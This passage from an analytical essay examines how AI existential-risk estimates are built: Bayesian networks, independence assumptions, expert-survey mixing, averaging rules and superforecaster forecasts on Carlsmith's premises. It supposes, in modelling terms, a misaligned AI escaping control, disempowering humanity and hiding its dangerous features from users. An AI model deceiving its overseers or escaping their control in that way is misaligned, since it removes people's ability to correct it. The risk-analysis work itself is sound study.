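1. The chance of affordable hardware, a viable design and a vulnerable society is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20, or 8.45%. The AI then certainly has enough power.
2. If users understand the system poorly, the chance that the AI is both misaligned and able to escape control is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If they understand it well, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Weighting these by 40% and 60% gives 47.2%.
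3. With all three dangers present, the incentive is 80% if users can't see them and 1% if they can. Each case is equally likely, so the average is 40.5%.
4. With the incentive, the chance that someone builds the AGI and it causes a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Without it, the chance is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The weighted average is 39.5%.
5. Multiplying 8.45% by 47.2% and 39.5% gives 1.58%.

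The author's 1.68% is the average of 10,000 runs, each with inputs drawn at random around the central values. The small gap may come from how the simulation handles draws below 0% or above 100%.

The essay gives only a 5.6% chance that anyone builds an AGI by 2043, which now looks too low. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would set the probabilities for hardware and design to nearly 100%. That change alone raises the 2070 risk to 3.7%. As with Carlsmith's chain, an early arrival should probably change other entries too.

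### Treating the factors as independent

Multiplying the factors' overall probabilities as if the factors were independent underestimates the risk, even if each probability is correct. Misaligned goals and escape from control each have an overall probability of 44.2%, enough power has 13%, and an AGI being built has 32.2%. The incentive has 65.8%, so a catastrophe has a 65.9% chance once the other four conditions hold. Multiplying the four conditions' probabilities by 65.9% gives 0.54%, about a third of the correct figure.

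Most of the error comes from counting the 65% chance of a viable design four times. All four conditions require a viable design, so each of their overall probabilities already includes that chance. Multiplying them together puts 17.9% where 65% should be, which makes the answer 3.6 times too low. In the network, learning that an AI has misaligned goals raises the chance that it can escape control from 44% to 69%, almost entirely because this implies that a viable design exists.

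Users' understanding of the system is also a common cause of misaligned goals and escape from control. But it changes the probability of each only from 60% to 80%, so ignoring it would lower the answer by 2%. How much a common cause matters depends on how strongly it affects the other variables, which a diagram without numbers doesn't show.

Together, the errors from these two common causes would make the answer about 3.7 times too low. It is actually 2.9 times too low, because the network also contains a dependence that works in the opposite direction.

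### How caution lowers the risk

People are less keen to deploy an AI they know to be dangerous, so the incentive to build and deploy is negatively dependent on the three dangers. Its probability is 65.8% overall, but only 40.5% when all three are present.

If the incentive stays at 65.8% whether or not the AI is dangerous, and the rest of the network is unchanged, step 4 gives 61.1% instead of 39.5%, and the risk rises from 1.6% to 2.4%. By this measure, caution removes about a third of the risk.

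That average slightly overstates the effect of caution, because it includes cases where nobody has a viable design. Those cases contain no dangers, so their incentive in the network is 80%. With a viable design, the average incentive is 58.1%, which gives a risk of 2.2%. Hiding the dangers from users altogether has a larger effect, because it also raises the average incentive.

| Version of the network | Risk by 2070 |
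|---|---|
| As the essay specifies it | 1.6% |
| All factors independent | 0.5% |
| Incentive unaffected by the dangers | 2.4% |
| Users never see the dangers | 2.9% |

An analyst who accounted only for the shared design would raise the estimate from 0.5% to about 2%, which is too high. In this network, the dangers tend to occur together, but human reactions to them partly compensate. It is therefore too broad to ask whether the factors in an AI risk model tend to go wrong together.

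The strength of that compensation depends heavily on the 1% entry in the incentive table. The author reasons that nobody would want an AI that neither does what they ask nor stays under control. But a company racing a competitor might deploy such an AI anyway, perhaps hoping to fix the problem in time. Changing the entry to 30% raises the risk to 2.1%. The network also has a single variable for everyone's incentive, although one reckless developer could be enough.

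### What missing arrows assume

The starting variables have no arrows between them, so the network treats them as independent. This is hard to defend for hardware and design, because cheap hardware lets researchers try more designs and a promising design attracts money for hardware. Carlsmith's first premise, that building advanced AI becomes possible and affordable, has a probability of 65%. The essay uses 65% each for the hardware and the design, so the chance of having both is only 42%. If the two always came together, that chance would be 65% and the risk would be 2.4%.

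The network is also missing an arrow for deception. It gives users a 50% chance of failing to see an AI's dangerous features, however dangerous the AI is, but a misaligned AI that can escape control has a reason to hide both facts. If users failed to recognise such systems 80% of the time, the average incentive in step 3 would be 64.2%, and the risk would again be 2.4%. Nearly all the benefit of caution would disappear because users would usually not see the danger.

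The author invites readers to add links like these. The essay's main advantage over a bare estimate is that a critic can point to one arrow, change it and recalculate. But a reader could not tell from the arithmetic that an arrow was missing.

### Filling in the tables

More arrows mean more probabilities to estimate. The table for a yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no causes has 2ᵏ rows, so each added cause doubles its size. The incentive has four causes, so its table has 16 rows. Adding competition between developers as a fifth cause would increase that to 32.

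The network uses 73 probabilities to describe 11 yes-or-no variables. Without the independence assumptions represented by its missing arrows, it would need 2,047. Forty-four of the 73 follow from the network's logic, such as the zero chance of building an AGI without a design. The other 29 are judgments, and 16 of those are in the incentive table.

The author colour-codes the entries in the conditional tables as following from logic, based on earlier analyses, or new, and calls the new ones plausible placeholders. Some of the starting values are just as uncertain. For example, the author gives arguments on both sides for the 20% probability of a vulnerable society and calls for more research. The risk is proportional to this probability, so raising it to 50% would raise the risk to 3.9%.

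The essay also misapplies a number from Carlsmith. It bases the 95% chance of catastrophe in its final table on his work, using the figure as the chance that a dangerous AI succeeds. But Carlsmith's 95% is the probability that permanent disempowerment of humanity would count as an existential catastrophe, which assumes that the AI has already disempowered humanity.

The author represents uncertainty about each input with a spread of values. The starting values, for instance, have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The simulation draws each input separately, as MTAIR's 2023 model does. If the values for hardware, design and society's vulnerability always rose and fell together, the average risk would be about 2.1% instead of 1.6%. So even a network with the right arrows can underestimate the risk if errors in its inputs are related.

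### When the order of events matters

The network's inputs change from year to year, but it calculates each year separately. It therefore can't represent a race between two events, such as solving alignment and losing control of an AI. Froolow, whose post on uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimates came up in the last section, modeled that race in a second essay.

In this model, each step has a duration as well as a probability. A simulation runs thousands of times to estimate which comes first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. If alignment or an unrelated disaster comes first, out-of-control AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

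Froolow took the inputs from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved before the catastrophe. Using the full spread of dates instead of only the medians cut the estimated risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

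Part of the reduction of about a third is probability that moved to other disasters. Froolow assumed that alignment gets solved in a single step, after which the risk is zero. In the model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk. That result assumes that alignment research is limited by time, but Froolow notes that the real constraint might be money or expertise.

The result also depends on how the simulation combines the dates, which Froolow picks at random from the survey answers. Suppose one respondent expects a catastrophe in 2050 and alignment in 2060, and another expects them in 2070 and 2080. Both expect the catastrophe first. If the simulation draws the two dates separately, it will sometimes pair the second person's catastrophe with the first person's alignment, and alignment will come first in a quarter of the runs. Drawing both dates from the same person would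 avoid this.

### Networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Researchers have since built Bayesian networks for narrower risks, where at least some data exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each network estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

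To find the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into steps such as getting into a network and moving through it. They estimate the probability of each step given the previous step and the AI's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The two benchmarks are Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The benchmark score acts as a common cause, like the hard or easy world in the first section, because a stronger AI can improve an attacker's chances at several steps. Including the score in the network captures the dependence between those steps.

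Conditioning on only the previous step is riskier. Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That works if an attacker can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues also say that the steps need not follow the order of a real attack. An expert told only that the previous step succeeded may then forget the earlier ones and miss the kind of link between non-neighbouring steps that the first section described.

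When an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the networks treat the methods as independent. As with the separate dangers in the first section, this overstates the risk if both tend to work against the same badly defended targets.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

Murray and colleagues estimated the case without AI from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. No such data connect benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so they asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

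That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the total risk it implied was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' figure.

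The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They were all the same model, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they were right. A second round didn't noticeably improve their answers, and the researchers dropped it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a fuller imitation of an expert panel, in which simulated experts share their reasons and revise their estimates.

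With the best AI available in late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges cut off a long upper tail, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

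Their simulation handles disagreement between experts better than the 2022 essay or MTAIR's 2023 model. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so it never combines one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next.

The networks don't capture every link between the factors. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, and larger payouts presumably would too. Suppose a year is equally likely to bring 100 attacks that cost $1 million each or 300 that cost $3 million each. The expected damage is $500 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives $400 million. Companies that suffer heavy losses might also improve their defences, which could have the opposite effect, but the networks leave out that response.

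*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. But a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Estimating all those correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a reason to keep models small.

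In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), a group with some of the same members, propose a different way to fill in the tables. They sketch a network for phishing but don't fill in its probabilities. They would treat each expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, with more cases for more confident experts, and then add real data. For example, an expert's estimate of 30% might count as 6 successes in 20 attempts. If 40 of the next 80 real attempts succeeded, the combined estimate would be 46 in 100.

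This gives confident experts more influence, which helps only if their confidence is justified. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The whole group could be wrong, so distance from the average doesn't measure error, but the result suggests that experts don't all mean the same thing by the confidence they state.

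The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues recommends building several models with different assumptions and placing more trust in results on which they agree. Such agreement helps only where the assumptions really differ. If every model treats its parameters as independent, they could all agree on a figure that is too low.

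## Expert surveys: what happens when answers are mixed as if independent

Murray and colleagues' cyberattack model takes all the values in a run from one expert. Froolow, whose model of a race between alignment and catastrophe is in the last section, instead mixed answers from different people in an earlier essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed people interested in AI risk and recombined their answers at random, so a single forecast could contain six people's views. He concluded that the best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, although multiplying the average answers to each question gives 18.7%.

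Froolow is the forum name of Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) lists the essay among the third-prize winners and adds that the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### The survey and the synthetic forecasts

Froolow recruited 42 people through the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions follow Carlsmith's premises but assume that someone has already invented AGI. They also ask whether people will deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task, because Froolow wanted to count only catastrophes from AI that is out of control. Each question assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

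| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than attractive misaligned AI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
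| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Respondents' direct estimate of the risk** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3. To average 42 people's answers, Froolow multiplies their odds, takes the 42nd root and converts the result back to a probability.

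Sandberg, Drexler and Ord introduced the mixing method in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They collected dozens of published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, each the product of seven factors. They then picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. About 30% of the results were below one civilisation, so the lack of any sign of aliens should not be very surprising.

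Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated, but they note that published estimates seem to depend heavily on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist. If an optimist chooses high values for several factors, drawing each factor's value from a different author hides that pattern.

Froolow generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts from his survey in the same way. Their geometric mean of odds is 1.6% and their arithmetic mean is 9.65%. The risk is below 3% in slightly more than half of the forecasts and 50% or higher in about 5% of them.

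He explains that many results are low because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise the result.

Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, the best way to build AGI turns out to be simulating a human brain, which might also make alignment easy. The answer picked for one question should then affect the answers picked for the others, but random mixing picks each one independently.

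### Keeping each person's answers together

A commenter on the essay suggested a direct test. If respondents' answers to different questions are unrelated, multiplying each person's own six answers should give about the same spread of totals as mixing them. Froolow ran the comparison:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Different people's answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

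He took this to mean that mixing might be lowering his result by about half. He didn't think this invalidated the approach, since he was dealing with uncertainty of a factor of ten or more. Part of the difference may arise because the two methods handle missing answers differently.

The arithmetic mean falls because mixing removes the covariance between the answers, as independent sampling does in MTAIR's 2023 model. Another commenter predicted that the arithmetic mean of the mixed forecasts would equal the product of the six separate arithmetic means. Froolow calculated that product as 9.74%, close to the 9.65% from his simulation.

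The geometric mean of the totals behaves differently. Suppose two people give probabilities x₁ and x₂ for one step and y₁ and y₂ for another. Then:

(x₁ × y₁) × (x₂ × y₂) = (x₁ × y₂) × (x₂ × y₁)

The left side keeps each person's answers together, while the right side swaps answers between people. Swapping doesn't change the geometric mean, however strongly the answers are correlated, because the geometric mean multiplies all the totals together before taking a root.

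This is exact for probabilities but only approximate for odds. The two are nearly equal when a total is small, so a probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204. But if a pessimist's answers multiply to 90%, the odds are 9. Mixing breaks up such high totals, which lowers the geometric mean of odds somewhat. This probably explains part of the drop from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Most of the fall from 17.3% to 1.6%, a factor of about 11, comes from changing the averaging rule rather than from mixing the answers as if they were independent. Changing the rule accounts for a factor of 6 to 7.5, depending on whether the change comes before or after the mixing. Mixing accounts for a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

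The test also casts doubt on Froolow's view that his respondents were consistent. He compared their direct estimate of 23.2% with the 18.7% he got by multiplying the average answers to each step. But the direct estimate is a geometric mean of odds across people, so it should be compared with the 2.3% that comes from multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the results in the same way. By that measure, the direct estimate is about ten times what the same people's answers to the steps imply.

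A few respondents with very low totals could account for some of this gap. Someone who answers 1% to four questions has a total of at most 1 in 100 million. Replacing a respondent whose total is 20% with that person would lower a 42-person geometric mean of odds by at least a third. Respondents may also have included other routes to catastrophe in their direct estimates, or updated too little on the earlier steps, as Soares suspected people do.

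### Aida and Bjorn

The commenter who first raised the problem of correlated answers described two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. A reader who trusts them equally can combine their answers in several ways:

| Method | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average the two totals | 47% |
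| Mix the steps independently, then average | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds of the two totals | 0.4% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 21% |

The comment contrasts 47% with 0.4%, and treats splitting the forecast into steps and taking a geometric mean as if they had the same effect, but they are separate choices. Mixing the answers alone lowers the estimate from 47% to 2.6%, because each of the six steps then has an average probability of 54.5%, and 0.545⁶ is about 0.026.

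Most of the mixed forecasts describe views that neither person holds. Six answers, each taken from either Aida or Bjorn, can be combined in 64 ways, and in 50 of these each person supplies between two and four answers. The one combination made up entirely of Bjorn's answers contributes more than half of the 2.6%.

If either Aida or Bjorn is right about all six steps, and each is equally likely to be, the chain rule gives a 47% chance that all six happen. Bjorn thinks the first step is nearly certain and Aida thinks it is unlikely, so if it happens, the chance that Bjorn is right rises from 50% to 91%. The chance of the second step is then also 91%, rather than the 54.5% average of their answers. If the second step happens too, the chance of the third is 98%. Mixing the answers as if the steps were independent ignores this evidence about who is right. An analyst who doesn't know whether the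 world is hard or easy ignores the same kind of evidence by using 50% for every protection.

The last row of the table helps explain the gap between Froolow's 18.7% and 1.6%. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and then multiplying. At each step, Bjorn's 99% offsets Aida's 10%, giving 77%. The 1.6% comes from multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the mean, so a high total does little to offset a tiny one. Changing the order lowers the average of Aida and Bjorn's estimates from 21% to 0.4%, without any mixing of their answers.

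Froolow replied that 0.4% seemed to him the better summary. He argued that averaging the totals treats Aida's view almost as if she had said 1%, which is thousands of times higher than her actual estimate. The average does barely depend on how small her number is, but if there is an even chance that Bjorn is right, the risk can't be much below 47%, whether Aida's total is one in a hundred or one in a million. Froolow added that both summaries are misleading and that readers should look at the whole distribution.

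### Which average should guide a bet?

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest that defined probabilities as betting odds the organisers would consider fair. One commenter tested the two averages with a bet on two coins, which you win only if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

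The arithmetic mean is 25%, and people in this position would win 25% of the time. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which implies an average loss of $11, so someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues for the arithmetic mean using the example of a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is exactly right and each is equally likely to be that expert, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $5.50, so selling it for $3.20 would lose money on average.

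The difference can be much larger. One critic of the geometric mean imagines two surveyors inspecting a holiday rental. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other says the chance is one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which would make the house seem safe to sleep in, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25%, which is far too high a risk.

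The forecaster Jaime Sevilla defends the geometric mean in the comments on Schukraft's announcement, arguing that the arithmetic mean gives too much influence to anyone with a high estimate. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and one says 90%. The arithmetic mean is 9.1%, almost all of it due to one person, while the geometric mean of odds is 0.25%. He adds that the geometric mean of odds has performed best on complex questions whose answers are now known.

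One test of methods for combining forecasts covered 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. Another covered 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more weight on recent predictions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122, a real but small advantage for the geometric mean. Nobody can run the same test on existential catastrophes.

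The geometric mean also has the useful property that forecasts can be updated before or after they are combined. If every forecaster agrees that new evidence doubles the odds, doubling each person's odds and then taking the geometric mean gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean first and then doubling it. The arithmetic mean of probabilities doesn't have this property.

The better rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they have noticed different evidence, or make unrelated errors, the geometric mean can combine what they know. If they hold rival theories and only one can be right, the arithmetic mean is correct. Sevilla himself recommends it for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Disagreement about AI risk often seems to be between rival theories, for example when one person expects AI abilities to jump abruptly and another expects steady progress.

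Ted Sanders, another commenter on Schukraft's announcement, at first objected to applying the Fermi paradox method to AI because a spread of possible probabilities for a single event averages out to one probability. MTAIR's members raised the same objection. After rereading the essay, Sanders accepted that Froolow was combining different people's forecasts rather than splitting up one person's probability. He then agreed with Sevilla that assuming independence was the bigger error.

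Sevilla would have combined each respondent's total using the geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3% from the direct test. Zach Stein-Perlman, in the same discussion, prefers the arithmetic mean of the mixed forecasts, which is about 9.7%. Correcting for dependence as well would raise that to 17.3%. Sevilla calls independence the core problem, but it makes little difference under the geometric mean he recommends and matters more under the arithmetic mean he rejects.

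Froolow had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and said he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to choose either rule here. He also withdrew a footnote where he had tried to justify his choice by how bets are scored. He thought arguing over summary figures missed his main point, that people should plan separately for high-risk and low-risk worlds.

His example is a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance, and other houses 1%. Finding out who wired the house would be worthwhile, because the owner should replace the wiring if it is dangerous but needs to do very little if it is safe.

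The example works because someone can check the facts about the electrician. A commenter pointed out that a 10% risk can be split in many ways, such as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. A split helps someone plan only if it corresponds to a feature of the world that their actions won't change. Froolow's low-risk forecasts combine answers from different respondents and don't necessarily correspond to any such feature.

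The 1.6% is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%, a larger change than he got from keeping each person's answers together.

### How correlated were the answers?

Froolow also calculated the correlations between respondents' answers. He found more correlation than he would expect by chance, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment, and more of it was positive than negative. He saw this as some evidence that people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic in general, but not as a major concern.

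Weak correlations can add up over six steps. If every pair of steps had a correlation of just 0.2 and the steps were equally uncertain, the variance of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale, would be double what it would be under independence. Testing pairs one at a time could miss this, because with 42 respondents a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

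Froolow gave another reason to think correlation didn't matter much. He merged two pairs of closely related steps, leaving four instead of six, and found that the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. But mixing barely affects that measure, so its stability is weak evidence about whether the answers are correlated. The share of very low forecasts, which is more sensitive to mixing, did fall somewhat.

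A count he gave in the comments shows a clearer pattern. Five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. If everyone answered all six questions, that makes 19 low answers out of 252, and three people gave ten of them. If low answers were spread at random, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and probably nobody would have given three or more.

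Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%. After mixing answers across respondents, at least 37% of the forecasts would contain such an answer. This would increase the share of low-risk forecasts even if the answers themselves stayed the same.

The LessWrong post that compared a sceptic to a trader with three losing bets looked for the same pattern among Carlsmith's reviewers. The reviewers, listed in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), include AI researchers, forecasters and academic philosophers, and two are anonymous. When their probabilities for the six premises were converted to log-odds, 13 of the 15 pairs of premises were positively correlated. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be 0.4%.

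The author warns readers to put almost no trust in this test. The 15 correlations aren't independent, since one reviewer who gives high answers throughout can make many of them positive at once. The 0.4% is the chance of such a result if there were no real pattern, which is different from the chance that there is no pattern given the result. The author also admits that they might have left the test out of the post if it had come out the other way.

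The data preparation may also have exaggerated the pattern. The author left out one anonymous reviewer. Soares gave some probabilities for combined premises, so the author split each one evenly between the separate premises, which gave 97.5% for two premises and 98.3% for three others. Soares was one of the most pessimistic reviewers, so filling in similar high values for him makes positive correlations more likely. With only about ten reviewers, his answers alone could affect many of the 15 results.

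### Shared causes and shared biases

Even a strong correlation between people's answers would not by itself show that the events are dependent. Froolow's questions are conditional, so respondents who think the steps tend to happen together should already have given higher answers for the later steps, and their totals include that dependence.

The correlation can affect how a reader should combine the respondents' answers. One commenter described the choice as whether to erase the correlation or preserve it. Mixing answers across respondents makes sense if the correlation comes mainly from errors in reasoning, and it also produces many more forecasts than there are respondents. If the correlation reflects how the world might be, each person's answers should stay together.

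The pattern could plausibly reflect the world. Froolow mentions that if AI turns out to be more revolutionary than expected, people will be keener to deploy it and less able to stop it. A respondent who expects this should give higher answers to several questions than one who doesn't. Their disagreement is then about a single common cause, and finding out who is right would change a reader's estimate for every step that cause affects.

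Some real causes would produce negative correlations instead. Froolow expected optimists to think that people won't deploy AI until they know it is safe. A respondent with that view might accept that alignment is hard but give a low probability to the later step where an AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage. The positive correlations he found don't rule out this effect, since a stronger positive link could hide it.

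But temperament or misunderstandings could also produce positive correlations. Froolow reports that respondents understood "alignment" differently, and that only some assumed no other existential catastrophe would come first. Someone who made that assumption might give higher answers to several questions without having a different view of AI.

How Froolow found participants may also matter. The self-described experts gave higher estimates than the full group on five of the six steps, with the largest gap on whether AGI would disempower humanity. Froolow suspects that people who already find AI worrying are more likely to become experts, so the experts' pessimism may not be a result of their expertise.

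The disagreement can matter even if a reader isn't sure it is real. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the two, Aida or Bjorn, has the right theory, in which case the risk is 47%. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that they differ only in temperament and the truth for each step is the average of their answers, in which case the risk is 2.6%. The overall risk is then about 25%, almost ten times the estimate from treating the disagreement as noise and averaging their answers at each step.

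The same uncertainty affects decisions about what to study. Froolow recommends more research into whether humanity could contain a power-seeking AI, because that step best distinguishes his low-risk forecasts from his high-risk ones. But his mixing procedure assumes that learning about one step provides no information about the others. If the difficulty of alignment is related to several later steps, as his correlations tentatively suggest, studying alignment could be more informative than his method implies.

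Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking respondents about other subjects. If the people who are pessimistic about AI also overestimate the chance of unrelated disasters, temperament becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers could also name a possible common cause, such as an abrupt jump in AI abilities, and ask for answers assuming it happens and assuming it doesn't. If respondents disagree much less under these assumptions, their disagreement was probably about whether the jump would happen.

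A later survey allows at least the basic check. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, for their probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith links to a public spreadsheet of their individual answers as well as the group's medians. The medians don't show how each person's answers are related, but anyone can use the spreadsheet to multiply each forecaster's six answers and compare the products with the results of mixing the answers as if they were independent.

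That survey, unlike Froolow's, also included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy, so forecasters who thought the product of their estimates was too low could say so. The question is useful because keeping each person's answers together preserves their view of how the steps are related, but can't correct for updating too little on the earlier steps.

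## Forecasting tournaments and conditional questions

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports forecasts from superforecasters who reviewed his argument. Their probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the chance that all six are true at 1% and, on a separate question, the chance of losing control of AGI at 6%. The figures differ partly because the questions cover different things and partly because of how the group's answers were combined.

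### From 0.2% to 6%

The 21 superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their final revisions in May 2023. The group's figure for each question is the median forecast.

| Premise | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
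| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the six medians** | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Median stated chance of all six** | 0.3% | 1% |

The product was three times the stated figure in 2022 and a fifth of it in 2023. The multiple-stage fallacy would make the product too low in both years, so it can't be the whole explanation.

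The final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures for the first three premises and far lower for the last three. He regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. Replacing the group's 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product to 0.5%.

The 6% answers a different question. It is the chance that humanity goes extinct or has its potential drastically reduced by 2200 because it loses control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The group gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the two medians imply a 2.4% chance of both. That is still more than 1%, but it covers 130 more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's premises to be true. (The 40% also looks low next to the 80% for premise 1. Carlsmith notes that AGI and APS systems have different definitions, but he isn't sure that this justifies such a large gap.)

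The product of the median estimates can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products, even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate two premises. One gives 10% and 10%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the last gives 90% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 1%, 18% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The results differ because the median for each premise comes from a different person. If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every premise, one person would supply all the medians, and the gap would disappear.

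Carlsmith's post includes the individual answers from 2022, which allow the comparison suggested in the last section. Twenty people gave a number for all six premises. When each person's own answers are multiplied together, the arithmetic mean of the results is 1.5%. Mixing answers between people, as if the answers were independent, lowers the mean to 0.9%, a drop similar to the one in Froolow's survey. But nearly all of the difference comes from one forecaster, whose answers multiply to 16%. Without that person, the mean is about 0.7% either way. The answers therefore show little sign of a general tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic about every premise.

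### Did the forecasters think their products were too low?

Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether the product of their six answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. It mentioned failing to condition on the earlier premises and avoiding extreme probabilities as possible reasons for a difference. Carlsmith quotes the question but does not summarize the answers.

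Eighteen people gave all six probabilities and a numerical total. For 13 of them, the total roughly matches the product of their six probabilities. Four gave a higher total and one gave a lower one. The matches are only weak, indirect evidence that people trusted the product, because totals such as 0.000009% almost certainly came from multiplying.

Two of the higher totals are far above the product of the forecaster's answers. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total is 15%. These forecasters may have thought that multiplying made the risk look too small. They may also have overlooked that each question assumed the earlier premises were true. The forecaster who gave a total of 5% answered 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, which look more like unconditional probabilities. Multiplying such answers counts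 the probabilities of the earlier premises more than once.

If a few people made the same mistake in 2023, it would have lowered the medians for the later premises but not the stated total. That could help explain why the group's product was 0.2% while its stated total was 1%, but the published medians can't confirm it.

### The 2022 tournament

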